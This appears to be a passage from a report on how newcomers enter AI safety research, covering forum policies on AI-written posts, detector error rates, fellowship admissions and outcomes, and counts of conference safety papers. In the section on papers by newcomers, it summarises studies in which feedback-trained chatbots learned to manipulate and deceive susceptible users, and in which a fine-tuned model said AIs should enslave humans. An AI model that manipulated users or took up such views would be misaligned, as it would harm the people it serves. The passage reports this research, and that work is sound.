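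TsviBT also questions the need to post AI text. If it contains something surprising that the author hasn't investigated, the author doesn't know enough to post it. If the author has investigated it, they could write something more interesting themselves. If nothing in it is surprising, there is little reason to post it.

TsviBT mainly argues that there is no mind behind a chatbot's words, at least as of 2025. The LessWrong team didn't want its policy to depend on that claim, and thought the fact that somebody other than the author had produced the text was enough to justify it. For example, a reader might ask why the author is so confident about a sentence, and the author would have to admit that they didn't write it and, on rereading, aren't that confident. The same could happen with a human ghostwriter.

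The argument is strongest for claims that readers can't check. A report that an experiment gave a surprising result is worth very little if nobody ran the experiment or was surprised. The argument is weaker for a proof or a computer program, which other people can test wherever it came from, and LessWrong does exempt code. JenniferRM, a user who disagreed with TsviBT, thought that humans are terrible at testimony too, and that a claim about the world is accurate or inaccurate whoever makes it. She has a point if the reader has time to check the claim, but a moderator who has to process 30 new users in a morning must rely much more on the author.

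### Objections to the 2026 rules

Established authors complained first. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of his past writing, and edits the result. By his reading of the policy, he would have had to label several of his most popular posts as AI output. He said in practice he would have broken the rule or published somewhere else. The moderators told him his posts were fine. All four he linked had scored 0.0 on the detector, and Habryka said he hadn't been thinking of dictation when he considered the policy.

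Nanda proposed that authors instead declare that they stand by a piece as much as if they had written it themselves. A moderator replied that this was roughly the real standard, but that people, including a fair number with high karma, were surprisingly bad at judging whether they met it. Authors who weren't sure could ask the team before publishing.

The written rule therefore covers more than the moderators enforce. Nanda, who already had a reputation, learned this by asking in public. A newcomer with the same habits would probably either follow the rule as written and submit a first post full of labelled blocks, or ignore it and hope for a low score.

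The rules are also hard on people who write English as a second language. These writers can publish awkward English or let an AI rewrite it, and either may put readers off. Light correction is allowed, but a full rewrite has to go in a block. One commenter who would have been happy to ban all AI writing still thought machine translation might deserve an exception. In 2024 Habryka found that people still learning English were among the few who improved a lot after feedback, so LessWrong has some reason to be patient with them.

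Another user had a similar problem with the 2025 policy. They wrote that their mind was "kind of weird" and that Claude translated their thoughts into normal language. In one discussion, a comment they wrote with Claude's help got 13 upvotes and one they wrote alone got 1. Two comments don't prove much, but the difference may explain why this user wanted to keep using Claude.

Raemon, by contrast, worried more than his colleagues that AI text would damage the site's culture. He thought that anyone who posts something implicitly promises that it is interesting and worth adding to the conversation. He would have preferred the blocks of AI text to look like quotations, so that people skimming wouldn't mistake them for the author's own words. Habryka had deliberately made the blocks subtle, because authors wouldn't use a label that made their work look like junk. A number of readers said they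 couldn't tell where a block ended.

Others thought the site should judge posts by their quality, regardless of who or what wrote them. A user called Dagon made this case to Raemon and attached a shorter version by Claude Opus 4.6, which he thought was better than his own comment and would have taken a tenth of the time. Raemon and another reader thought the AI version had less substance. It included the obvious point that readers need a signal of a post's quality, but left out Dagon's more interesting question of why the site welcomes AI-assisted posts from junior researchers but not from outsiders. Dagon reread it and changed his mind. He decided that heavy AI involvement was an acceptable proxy for low quality, although he didn't expect it to remain one. This is only one comment by one model, but it supports the moderators' belief that authors are poor judges of the AI text they post.

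A commenter in the same discussion gave what may be the best reason to care about authorship even if AI writing improves. LessWrong accepts imperfect work from students because they learn from the feedback. If AI-written posts reach the same standard, a rule based only on quality would admit so many of them that they would crowd out the students' work, without anyone learning anything. The commenter suggested a separate channel with lower standards for student contributions.

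A rule about wording also doesn't prevent false claims that an author finds with an AI's help and then puts in their own words. LessWrong's moderators had promoted a post about solar storms whose author used AI in the research. Jeffrey Heninger showed it to an expert and reported that the plasma physics was mostly wrong. A team member who had just defended the post conceded it contained more errors than he would have wanted. He still thought its main thesis was fine and that critics were wrong to focus on the use of AI.

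### Automatic labels on the EA Forum

The EA Forum first asked authors to disclose AI writing themselves, which worked badly. Some people added disclosures when they had only used AI for research or hadn't used it at all, while others posted low-effort AI text under a note saying they had substantially edited it. One reader was tired of reading disclaimers at the top of so many posts.

In July 2026 the EA Forum (2026) switched to automatic labels based on Pangram, the same commercial detector that LessWrong uses. A post gets either no label or one marking it as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. The team uses broad bands to avoid relying on the exact scores, and it set the boundaries so that some posts containing a little AI text will go unlabelled. Authors can see the label while drafting and dispute it with the moderators.

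The team calls this the liberal option, a middle course between banning AI text and leaving everything to votes. It rejected a ban because some writers find AI very helpful and some readers don't mind it. It didn't rely on votes alone because AI posts can look worth reading until a reader notices that they contain only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas.

Readers disagreed about whether the wording was the right thing to label. One argued that a person could restate an AI's bad reasoning in their own words and get no label, while someone who checked every claim but let an AI draft the text would get one. Another replied that votes can deal with bad research but can't show him whether he is talking to a person, which he thought he had a right to know. People who mainly want good arguments will probably never agree on this rule with those who mainly want human company.

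A newcomer's first post will now probably never appear on LessWrong if it is mostly AI-written. It can appear on the EA Forum with a label, and readers can decide whether to read it.

### How often the detectors are wrong

When LessWrong announced its 2025 policy, one participant predicted that text from the best models would become much harder to detect over the year. Another said that it already had, and that the team's ability to spot AI text might break down within months. So far this has been too pessimistic about ordinary AI text.

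Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three AI-text detectors in June 2026. It used 495 passages by 99 human authors, all from before ChatGPT, and passages by three leading models. Each model wrote some passages from a simple request. For the others, it read five samples of an author's work and tried to imitate them.

| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Simple AI passages missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
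|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | under 1% | 18% | 29% |

Pangram missed nearly half of the scientific passages in which Gemini imitated an author, though the test included only 33 such passages. This matters for alignment forums because many posts there read like scientific papers. It also makes Nanda's scores of 0.0 harder to interpret. He gives Gemini samples of his writing, much as Epoch AI did, so a low score could mean that most of the words are his or that Gemini imitates him well. Pangram will nearly always catch people who don't try to hide their use of AI, but someone with a little skill has a fair chance of avoiding detection.

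False accusations matter more to honest newcomers, and some had told LessWrong that they hadn't used AI. In *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, Ruby (2026) looked for such mistakes by running Pangram on 1,226 passages from LessWrong's archive, written before 2020 by 658 authors and chosen because they seemed likely to trigger it. Pangram flagged none of them and none of another 631 passages from 2020 to 2022. If the pre-2020 passages were a random sample, the true error rate for such writing would very likely be below about 0.25 percent.

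That rate may not apply to today's newcomers. People who read chatbot prose every day could be picking up its habits. Ruby's passages came from people who wrote well enough for LessWrong before 2020, and Epoch AI's human authors were well-known writers, so neither test is much evidence about first-time authors working in a second language.

Ruby also sampled 160 posts a year, half by new users and half by established ones. Between 2024 and 2026, the share Pangram flagged rose from 16 to 74 percent for new users' submissions and from 3 to 6 percent for established users' posts. With 80 posts in each group, the increase for established users is about three posts and could easily be chance, but the increase for new users is far too large for that.

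If these figures are right, most of the growth in submissions was AI text. Suppose LessWrong received 100 submissions from new users in part of 2024, of which 84 passed the detector. Total submissions more than tripled in 2025. If submissions from new users also tripled, to 300, then 78 would pass at the 2026 rate. The number of people sending in their own writing would have hardly changed. This is only a rough estimate, because the dates don't match exactly and the tripling includes submissions from established users.

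This is the strongest evidence of dilution in submissions since ChatGPT came out. It is weaker evidence of dilution in what visitors read, because LessWrong rejects most of these posts before they are published.

### A limit that needs no detector

The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals review them, chose a cruder method, limiting each submitter to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026) announced the limit and called it a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363, and moderators were seeing more thin papers of narrow scope. A cap doesn't depend on recognising AI text, so it can't lead to false accusations. But it restricts careful, prolific researchers as much as careless ones, and it can't stop growth that comes from more people submitting. According to *Submissions to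 preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, November 2026), arXiv received 42,152 papers in October, about 4 percent more than the month before. LessWrong already limits new users to two posts a week, and most of its problem comes from first-time submitters, so a cap like this would hardly help there.

### Which advice still holds

A commenter on the 2025 essay about false breakthroughs assumed that language models can't produce or verify new ideas. The essay's author, eggsyntax, disagreed even then. Some people had responded by mocking the idea of using AI in science. In an addendum, eggsyntax told them they were wrong, because an idea's validity doesn't depend on its origin.

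AI systems have proved famous conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. They have also produced major results in mathematics, computer science and cryptography, all of which were on the 2025 list of subjects in which people were especially likely to fool themselves. A moderator can't reject a theorem because a chatbot helped with it, or even because a chatbot did all the work.

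Independent checking is still good advice, and professionals need it too. OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by one of its models on 6 October and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October). An amateur who checks work only with the chatbot that helped produce it could miss a similar error for months.

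For pure mathematics, eggsyntax had said the experimental step didn't quite apply and had no replacement to suggest. Proof checkers such as Lean, which verifies every step of a formal proof, now provide much of the missing check. About 45 percent of OpenAI's papers came with code for such a check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). An amateur can use the same software for free. But it confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, and a chatbot could easily prove something trivial and give it a grand name, so somebody who understands the subject still has to read the statement.

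Few claims about alignment can be verified with a proof checker. Most are about how AI systems behave, so the advice to make a prediction and test it still applies, and AI agents have made testing much easier. The first check has probably also become more useful, since a better model is more likely to find a real mistake. The model still has to be one that hasn't spent months on the project, and the person can't keep asking new models until one approves.

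The old list of suspicious words has become the least reliable warning sign. The posts that divided LessWrong's moderators in early 2026 didn't mention fractals or awakenings. Their authors had run experiments and often admitted that they weren't experts, but they had usually left out the one sentence eggsyntax wanted in every write-up, explaining why the result is interesting and important.

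## How training programmes selected and prepared newcomers

Training programmes try to teach newcomers to explain why their research matters. At MATS, a mentoring programme that first ran in the winter of 2021–22, participants have to submit a plan explaining which danger they are worried about and how their project would reduce it. Programmes like this also decide which newcomers get a mentor and a few months' income, so they probably have more influence than any forum over who becomes a researcher.

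### From a first course to a fellowship

The field has no official entry route. A reader commenting on *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* (Clay, 2025) described the usual path for a young aspiring researcher as taking an introductory course, applying for the competitive paid fellowships just in case, doing an unpaid part-time project, and then applying for the fellowships again.

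BlueDot Impact runs one of the main introductory courses, in which small groups read about alignment and discuss it. According to its *2022 AI Alignment course impact*, 450 people applied in 2022 and 342 received offers, at a cost of about £440 per student. Staff mostly did not know which students did the reading, or even which ones attended.

BlueDot later kept better records. Jones (2024) reported in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that half of the participants completed a project, up from 36 percent in March. Reviewers rated 56 percent of the submitted projects as high-quality, up from 42 percent. About 28 percent of participants therefore produced a high-quality project in June, compared with about 15 percent in March.

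ARENA, an in-person course in London, teaches the engineering needed to run experiments on AI models. One early MATS participant wished they had learned more machine learning at ARENA first and gone to MATS a year later. SPAR and AI Safety Camp offer part-time projects that people can usually do alongside a degree or a job. SPAR was running more than 80 projects in 2025, but readers of Clay's essay disagreed about whether the programme was still easy to get into.

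MATS is full-time and lasts 10 to 12 weeks, in Berkeley or London. Participants work with a mentor on a research project and can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, about 80 percent of recent applicants for this extension were successful.

AI companies have started similar programmes. *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute* (Almeida, 2026) reports that Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months and pays $3,850 a week. More than 80 percent of the first group produced papers and over 40 percent then joined Anthropic, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship that began in September 2026.

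### How hard it is to get in

MATS accepted a third of its applicants in summer 2022, when it first held open applications. Four years later it made offers to about one in seventeen.

| Programme | Applicants | Places or offers | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, 2022 | 450 | 342 offers | 76% |
| MATS, summer 2022 | – | – | 33% |
| MATS, summer 2023 | 461 | 69 for training, 60 for research | 15%, then 13% |
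| MATS, winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | 15% |
| MATS, summer 2024 | 1,184 | about 90 | about 8% |
| MATS, winter 2024–25 | 878 | 77 | 9% |
| MATS, summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | 7% |
| MATS, winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | – | about 8% |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offers | 6% |

The application counts from summer 2024 onwards come from *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* and *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, two of MATS's unsigned analyses of its admissions data. Their written conclusions sometimes contradict their tables, and the tables are more reliable. The 8 percent figure for winter 2025–26 is only what one applicant heard.

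The shares aren't all based on the same count of applicants. In summer 2025 MATS accepted about 7 percent of the people who completed every stage but 4.3 percent of those who sent in the first form, which implies about 2,300 first forms. In 2026 MATS screened everyone before letting them apply to mentors, so that year's 2,203 applicants are probably more comparable to the 2,300 than to the 1,454 in the table. If so, MATS became no harder to enter between 2025 and 2026. Some people also appear in more than one year's total, since about 26 percent of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*.

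Degrees are a crude measure of ability, but they give no sign that MATS applicants became less qualified as numbers grew. Between summer 2024 and winter 2025–26, the share with doctoral-level education rose from 20 to 28 percent, while the share with a bachelor's degree fell from 44 to 35 percent. The doctoral share appears to drop to 8 percent in summer 2026, but the percentages for that summer add up to only 75, so the missing quarter may include many of the doctorates.

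Other fellowships are at least as selective. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open* puts Pivotal's usual acceptance rate at about 3 percent and the range for similar programmes at 1 to 5 percent. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of hiring and training, forecast that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships that year. This is about twice the field's estimated full-time workforce in 2025, although some people complete more than one fellowship. Several programmes still left places unfilled.

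Selection takes a lot of applicants' time. yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, recorded spending 22 hours on an unsuccessful MATS application, including 13 on forms for particular mentors. If applicants averaged even 10 hours, the 1,296 who applied that winter spent more than six years of full-time work in total. Some of that work can be used again, since yeedrag recommends polishing the MATS answers and submitting them elsewhere.

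### How MATS chooses people

MATS staff can't judge every kind of safety research, so they pick advisers to help choose mentors, and the mentors pick participants. *MATS mentor selection*, by Daniel Filan and Ryan Kidd of MATS, describes how this worked for winter 2024–25. The programme expected to take 80 participants, but 87 researchers applied to be mentors and wanted 223 participants in total. Twelve advisers rated the applicants from 1 to 10. MATS generally accepted those who averaged 7 or more, and took some who scored between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied. After a reader objected that nobody could check the process without knowing who the advisers were, MATS named ten of them.

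For years, mentors made most of the selection decisions after that. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda asked applicants to spend about 10 hours on a small open problem and show him their progress. Another mentor asked applicants for their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, and why they preferred it. In winter 2023–24, mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6 to 33 percent, according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Drew, Kidd and Vaughan, 2024).

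MATS would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one. LessWrong's moderators faced the same choice, but a weak participant takes up a mentor's time every week for months, far more than the few minutes a reader loses to a bad post. In winter 2023–24, 74 percent of mentors said mentoring took time away from their own projects.

In summer 2026 MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time. It used language models for the early marking. Applicants generally weren't supposed to use one to write their answers. Of 2,203 applicants, 1,991 passed the first screening and 804 went on to apply to mentors. Mentors ranked 189 of them, and MATS made 126 offers.

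When MATS scored applicants for experimental research, research skills counted for half, technical ability for 35 percent and soft skills for the rest. It multiplied the research mark by 1 for directly relevant experience, 0.85 for experience in a neighbouring area and 0.6 for anything more distant. A biologist's research mark of 9 out of 10 could therefore fall to 5.4, below the 6 of someone from the field. This weighting counts against the outsiders who are most likely to bring in unfamiliar methods, though it may be a sensible guess about who will finish a project in twelve weeks. Applicants also need, in practice, to have produced some research already, as Labenz put it in a January 2026 interview with Kidd, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*.

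Selection is not very precise. MATS (2026) found that a coding test predicted who got in but not how highly mentors later rated them. MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, and most of them had done well on the test. This makes it harder to detect a link between scores and ratings, so the result doesn't show that the test is useless. Altogether, information from the applications explained 8 to 34 percent of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort.

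Mentors' average ratings of participants stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from summer 2024 to winter 2025–26. If growth had lowered the quality of participants, these ratings should have fallen, unless mentors also relaxed their standards. The ratings are a fairly blunt measure, though, because mentors who liked a participant tended to give high marks for everything.

### How mentors shape what newcomers study

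A MATS applicant with an original idea still needs a mentor who wants to supervise it. In summer 2023, one mentor took nobody because none of the applications were good enough. Another applicant's good idea could have been turned down because no mentor worked on anything similar. A count of the projects MATS supported would leave out both that applicant and the idea.

Participants had varying freedom to choose their research. About a quarter of those surveyed for *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* had complete control over their research direction. Another quarter picked a project from a list or had one assigned, and the rest were somewhere in between. In 2026, mentors still differ in how much choice they give. A cybersecurity group assigns the direction but leaves the tactics to participants, while the theorist Abram Demski settles on a topic with each person by the second week. In the largest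 group, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects. Participants try some out for about a week before stating their preferences, and can also pitch their own ideas.

Applicants don't always get the mentor they most want. Of the 108 people who had accepted offers for summer 2026, 37 percent joined their first-choice group and 61 percent joined one of their top three, according to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*. Most of the others had ranked their group lower or submitted no ranking.

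MATS has changed its research categories over the years, so its figures don't form a clean series:

| Area | Projects, summer 2023 | Talks, winter 2023–24 | Would-be mentors, winter 2024–25 | Accepted mentors, winter 2024–25 | Participants, winter 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | about 20% | 52% | 28% | 18% | 23% |
| Evaluations | about 33% | – | 16% | 21% | 22% |
| Oversight and control | – | – | 21% | 29% | 31% |
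| Agency, mostly theory | – | – | 17% | 16% | 13% |
| Governance | – | – | 17% | 16% | 10% |

The 20 percent for summer 2023 covers only mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a model. The comparable figure for the following winter is 37 percent, so mechanistic interpretability became much more common.

MATS thought it was supporting too much mechanistic interpretability. It had about 60 participants in a field it estimated at roughly 500 technical researchers, and it worried that supporting too many mentors of one kind would accidentally steer the whole field. Drew, Kidd and Vaughan announced that MATS would reduce its work on mechanistic interpretability and do more on evaluations, oversight and control.

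A year later, interpretability researchers were the largest group of would-be mentors, but MATS accepted only 7 of 24, compared with 11 of 18 in oversight and control. Newcomers in that cohort worked on different subjects from the previous winter's largely because MATS and its advisers had chosen different mentors. The change only partly reflects a shift in newcomers' interests.

Mentor selection changed the mix of research areas without narrowing it much. Two would-be mentors picked at random had a 20 percent chance of working in the same area, compared with 22 percent for two participants. But a measure based on five broad areas can miss a lot of repetition, and people with very unusual agendas may not have applied to be mentors. Only one of the twelve advisers worked on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems.

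Participants have also started new lines of work. *Apply to MATS 8.0* says they helped develop at least seven research agendas, including gradient routing, which trains a network so that particular abilities end up in chosen parts of it. An advertisement naturally lists successes, and some of the agendas predate ChatGPT. Still, some participants clearly found new approaches while working under a mentor.

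### What became of the participants

| Programme | Who the data cover | Follow-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, 2022 | 342 people offered places | About two years | 123 working on AI safety roughly full-time |
| MATS, first four cohorts | 72 respondents, a 46% response rate | About six months to two years | 78% working on alignment |
| MATS, 2025 survey | 123 respondents, no published response rate | From a few months to several years | About 64% had published since MATS |

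BlueDot searched online for its 342 students from 2022 and sent them a survey in January 2024. It estimated that 18 of them were working on AI safety when it accepted them, and that 123 were two years later. That is 36 percent of the students, though BlueDot reports 37 percent.

Most of the additional 105 had already wanted to work in the field. Twenty had shown no interest in an AI safety career when they applied, and BlueDot believed that most of these wouldn't have entered the field without the course. If none of the 20 would have, the course cost about £7,500 for each additional person, which is cheap. But in the two years after the course, OpenAI released ChatGPT and AI safety organisations hired a lot of people, so some of the 20 might have changed their plans anyway. These students had also found alignment before November 2022, so their outcomes show what a course can do, but they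 don't count as newcomers themselves.

In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), the 78 percent of respondents working on alignment includes 49 percent who had jobs or internships in the field and 29 percent who were researching it independently. The 46 percent response rate implies about 157 alumni in total. The share of all alumni working on alignment would be 36 percent if everyone who didn't respond had left the field, and 90 percent if they had all stayed. The true share is probably closer to the top of that range, since alumni who work in the field are easy to find, but the survey alone can't establish that.

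In the same survey, 68 percent had published alignment research, most commonly as LessWrong posts. In the 2025 survey, about a third of the 106 alumni with usable cohort data reported a paper at a leading conference, though MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer. MATS now says on its website that 75 percent of people who took part before 2026 work in the field.

### Training or selection?

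Suppose a programme admits 100 people and 75 of them work in the field two years later. If 70 would have ended up there anyway, the programme added 5 people, but if only 20 would have, it added 55. A survey of participants would give the same result in both cases, because nobody can observe what those 100 people would have done without a place.

This is a serious problem for MATS because it deliberately picks people who already look likely to succeed, so one would expect high retention even if the programme taught nothing. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 participants what they would have done otherwise, 24 percent said alignment research without a mentor and 13 percent said the same work with one. Kidd has said that MATS emphasises speeding up researchers more than converting people from other fields, partly because producing a researcher takes a long time and many drop out.

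MATS participants think the programme taught them something. In the 2024 survey, 78 percent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS, though "possibly" is vague. When the 2025 survey asked how MATS had helped, 32 people mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV and 21 a reference from their mentor. A stronger CV helps its owner, but if two equally good people want the same job, it only changes which of them gets it.

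Comparing participants with all rejected applicants wouldn't solve this, because those rejected were weaker to begin with. A programme could instead draw lots among the applicants it can't decide between. Failing that, MATS could track the people on its waiting list. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 63 people who didn't receive offers, and they were presumably quite similar to the weakest of the 126 who did. With groups this size, MATS could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 20 percentage points in the share who stay in the field, so it would need to combine several cohorts. Many people on the list will also join another fellowship, so the study would measure how much better MATS is than the alternatives, which may be more useful to a funder choosing between programmes.

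### Three papers by probable newcomers

Someone who joined MATS after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 wasn't necessarily a newcomer, because the programme expects applicants to know the field already. A publication record is a slightly better guide, though it doesn't account for years of reading beforehand. Based on publication records, at least three well-known papers probably have lead authors who entered the field after that date.

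Nina Panickssery, then called Nina Rimsky, was in the summer 2023 MATS cohort and appears to have begun publishing on alignment that summer. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), she and her colleagues compared a model's internal activity on pairs of examples that differed in one behaviour, such as flattery. They averaged the differences, then added or subtracted the result from the model's activity as it wrote, which made the behaviour more or less common without retraining. The paper won an award at a leading language-technology conference in 2024. Its co-authors Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner were both MATS mentors in summer 2023. When MATS later asked mentors about their biggest impact, one named the whole line of work on steering, which came from an earlier cohort. Panickssery made a strong contribution to an agenda her mentors already had.

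In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and his colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of the users were easy to manipulate, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. MATS lists this research among the notable results of its summer 2024 cohort, and that date makes it likely that Williams was a newcomer. Critics of training on human feedback had long objected that a model will learn to please its raters. The study showed a form of this problem that a company could easily miss if it checked only average behaviour.

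The most influential of the three is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues. They trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave sinister answers to questions unrelated to code, for example that AIs should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model gave none. The effect went away when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The flawed code alone therefore didn't cause the effect, and the apparent intention behind it seems to have mattered.

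Betley's earlier alignment papers, from 2024, were also with Owain Evans, the senior author of *Emergent Misalignment* and another former MATS mentor. But *Emergent Misalignment* gave other researchers a new phenomenon to explain, which makes it the best example here of diversification.

All three lead authors had experienced collaborators, so the papers don't show what newcomers would have done alone. They are also famous successes, so they don't indicate how often newcomers produce work this good.

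### Was MATS building a mass movement?

In 2023 some people in AI alignment criticised programmes like MATS for trying to grow the field too quickly. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd (2023) took three of their objections seriously and answered each.

Critics said there weren't enough jobs for everyone being trained. Kidd replied that alumni had already started three teams or organisations that hired people, including Apollo Research, and that he expected public interest in AI to attract more employers and funders. More did arrive, but the critics were partly right. In the 2024 survey, 39 percent of alumni said they would benefit from job recommendations. One had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and had begun to doubt whether it was worthwhile. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the field now has plenty of junior researchers but not enough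 senior ones to supervise them.

They also worried that MATS would train people who went on to make AI more powerful. Kidd thought most participants would have worked in machine learning anyway, since the typical one was already a graduate student in a technical subject. He guessed, with reasons but no measurement, that adding one typical MATS participant to safety work was worth adding 5 to 10 typical researchers to work on making AI more capable. In the 2024 survey, only 1 of 72 alumni said they worked on capabilities, and two late replies raised the count to 3 of 74. People on the safety teams of AI companies generally counted themselves as working on alignment, but critics who think those teams help the companies race ahead would disagree.

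The remaining objection was that newcomers who were naive, or who deferred too much to their mentors, would lower the standard of thinking in the field. MATS told participants to "download but don't defer", meaning that they should learn how a mentor sees the problem without simply adopting that view. It housed people with different mentors together, invited speakers who disagreed with each other, and let several participants switch mentors. These are sensible precautions, but MATS hasn't published a measure of deference, so it's hard to know how well they worked.

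Kidd's answers are also in tension with each other. To avoid training people for the wrong kind of work, MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth and in places where people already cared about AI risk, such as LessWrong and the EA Forum. That probably kept out many people who would have lowered the average, but it also meant recruiting from a community whose members had often read the same things. MATS advertised more widely for summer 2023, including on a popular YouTube channel, and expected somewhat weaker applicants as a result. When Kidd wrote, it had not seen a huge influx from these sources.

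### People who don't want to be researchers

Christopher Clay finished a selective fellowship for school-age students and then spent six months applying for others without success. He concluded that the programmes were mostly looking for the wrong people. In 2025 he counted more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships, of which only three were for people who didn't want to do research. None of the three accepted more than 2 percent of applicants. Yet 25 leaders in effective altruism had ranked leadership, policy expertise and media skills as the most valuable to recruit for.

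Clay argued that research fellowships filter out people who would be excellent at something else. Someone just below the standard for a fellowship might be among the best available candidates for a job in government or advocacy, but such people keep applying for fellowships because those are the visible way into the field. Employers then prefer former fellows, even for jobs that don't involve research. If he is right, the field could study a wider range of topics every year and still recruit one type of person.

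He imagined two candidates for a senior management job: a researcher who had been through MATS, and an experienced manager with a business degree who had discovered AI safety in mid-career. He thought many employers would wrongly prefer the researcher. An experienced hiring manager replied that, given only this information, they would choose the researcher too. They had trained researchers to manage people, but couldn't give a manager enough technical understanding to set good priorities. A mathematician agreed, having once taught maths to non-technical people at an effective altruism organisation and seen every student drop out.

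This is a good answer for people who manage technical research, but it doesn't help much with Clay's other examples. A press officer or a head of operations needs to understand the field but doesn't need to be able to direct experiments. Another commenter better explained the lack of operations fellowships by arguing that a beginner's failed research project usually does little harm, while badly run operations can damage an organisation.

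Clay also pointed out that fellowships receive more applications each year than there are people working in AI safety. The number of applications overstates how many people the field is turning away, because the same person may apply to five programmes and try again the next year. But *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* argues that capable people eventually leave for other fields simply because they need a job.

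The 2026 review of hiring supports much of what Clay said. It found 15 to 20 fellowships in governance and policy, with perhaps several hundred people finishing each year, so policy isn't as neglected as his count suggests. Jobs in operations and in running programmes were still hard to fill. Many attracted hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom had both the experience and the knowledge of AI safety that employers wanted. A new fellowship could teach the knowledge in a few months but would have to recruit people who already had the experience.

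Programmes have begun to respond. ML4Good, which runs short training camps, created one for people interested in governance. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announced a track for people who want to found organisations or build the field, as part of a move to three cohorts a year. The track's first participants started only this autumn, so it is too early to say whether they will get the jobs that researchers have been filling.

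## What published research shows

The three main machine-learning conferences accepted 2,328 AI safety papers between 2019 and 2026. MATS, a programme for newcomers, led 48 of them (about 2 percent), more than any other organisation on a list of safety groups, laboratories and funders. Most of the others came from people with no visible link to any organisation on the list.

These figures come from a count that researchers published in 2026 with a grant from BlueDot. It covers the conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, where a paper carries about as much weight as a journal article does in other sciences. Reviewers accept 20 to 30 percent of submissions, so weak work is much harder to publish there than on LessWrong.

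### Safety papers since 2019

The researchers gave the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 accepted papers to a large language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. It sorted the papers into four classes: AI safety, defined as risks from advanced models and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to the paper on a seven-point scale. The prompts and the model's reasoning about each paper are public.

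| Year | Papers on safety | Safety as a share of all papers | Papers on any subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers rose about 21-fold between 2022 and 2026, even though the last row covers only two of the three conferences. The growth of the conferences explains little of this rise. If safety had kept its 2022 share, the 2026 conferences would have accepted about 115 safety papers.

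The steepest rise in papers came in 2024, and that timing fits the release of ChatGPT much better than the timing of the jump in AI posts on LessWrong does. Authors submit papers several months before a conference, so some of the 2023 papers were finished before ChatGPT came out, and 2024 was the first year when every paper was submitted after it. But established researchers could study chatbots too, so newcomers may not have written the extra papers.

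The model must have misclassified some papers, but a steady error rate can't explain the growth. If it wrongly labelled 0.5 percent of all other papers as safety research, about 25 of the 48 papers counted in 2022 would be mistakes, compared with about 55 of the 999 in 2026. The true increase would then be about 41-fold rather than 21-fold, because false positives would make up a larger share of the 2022 count.

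A change in how authors describe their work is a bigger problem. The model was given only titles and abstracts, and authors in 2020 might not have used the word "alignment" for a technique that makes language models follow instructions. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, a 2023 list of active research agendas, predicted that alignment's new fame would attract opportunists and people who misused the word. Its compilers had already partly stopped using the term "AI safety" because people kept broadening its meaning. Some of the growth in the table is probably existing kinds of work under a new name, though renaming is unlikely to explain most of a twentyfold rise.

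### How varied the papers are

Six topics make up almost nine-tenths of the safety papers:

| Topic | What the research tries to do | Papers, 2019–2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what a model is computing internally | 657 | 28% |
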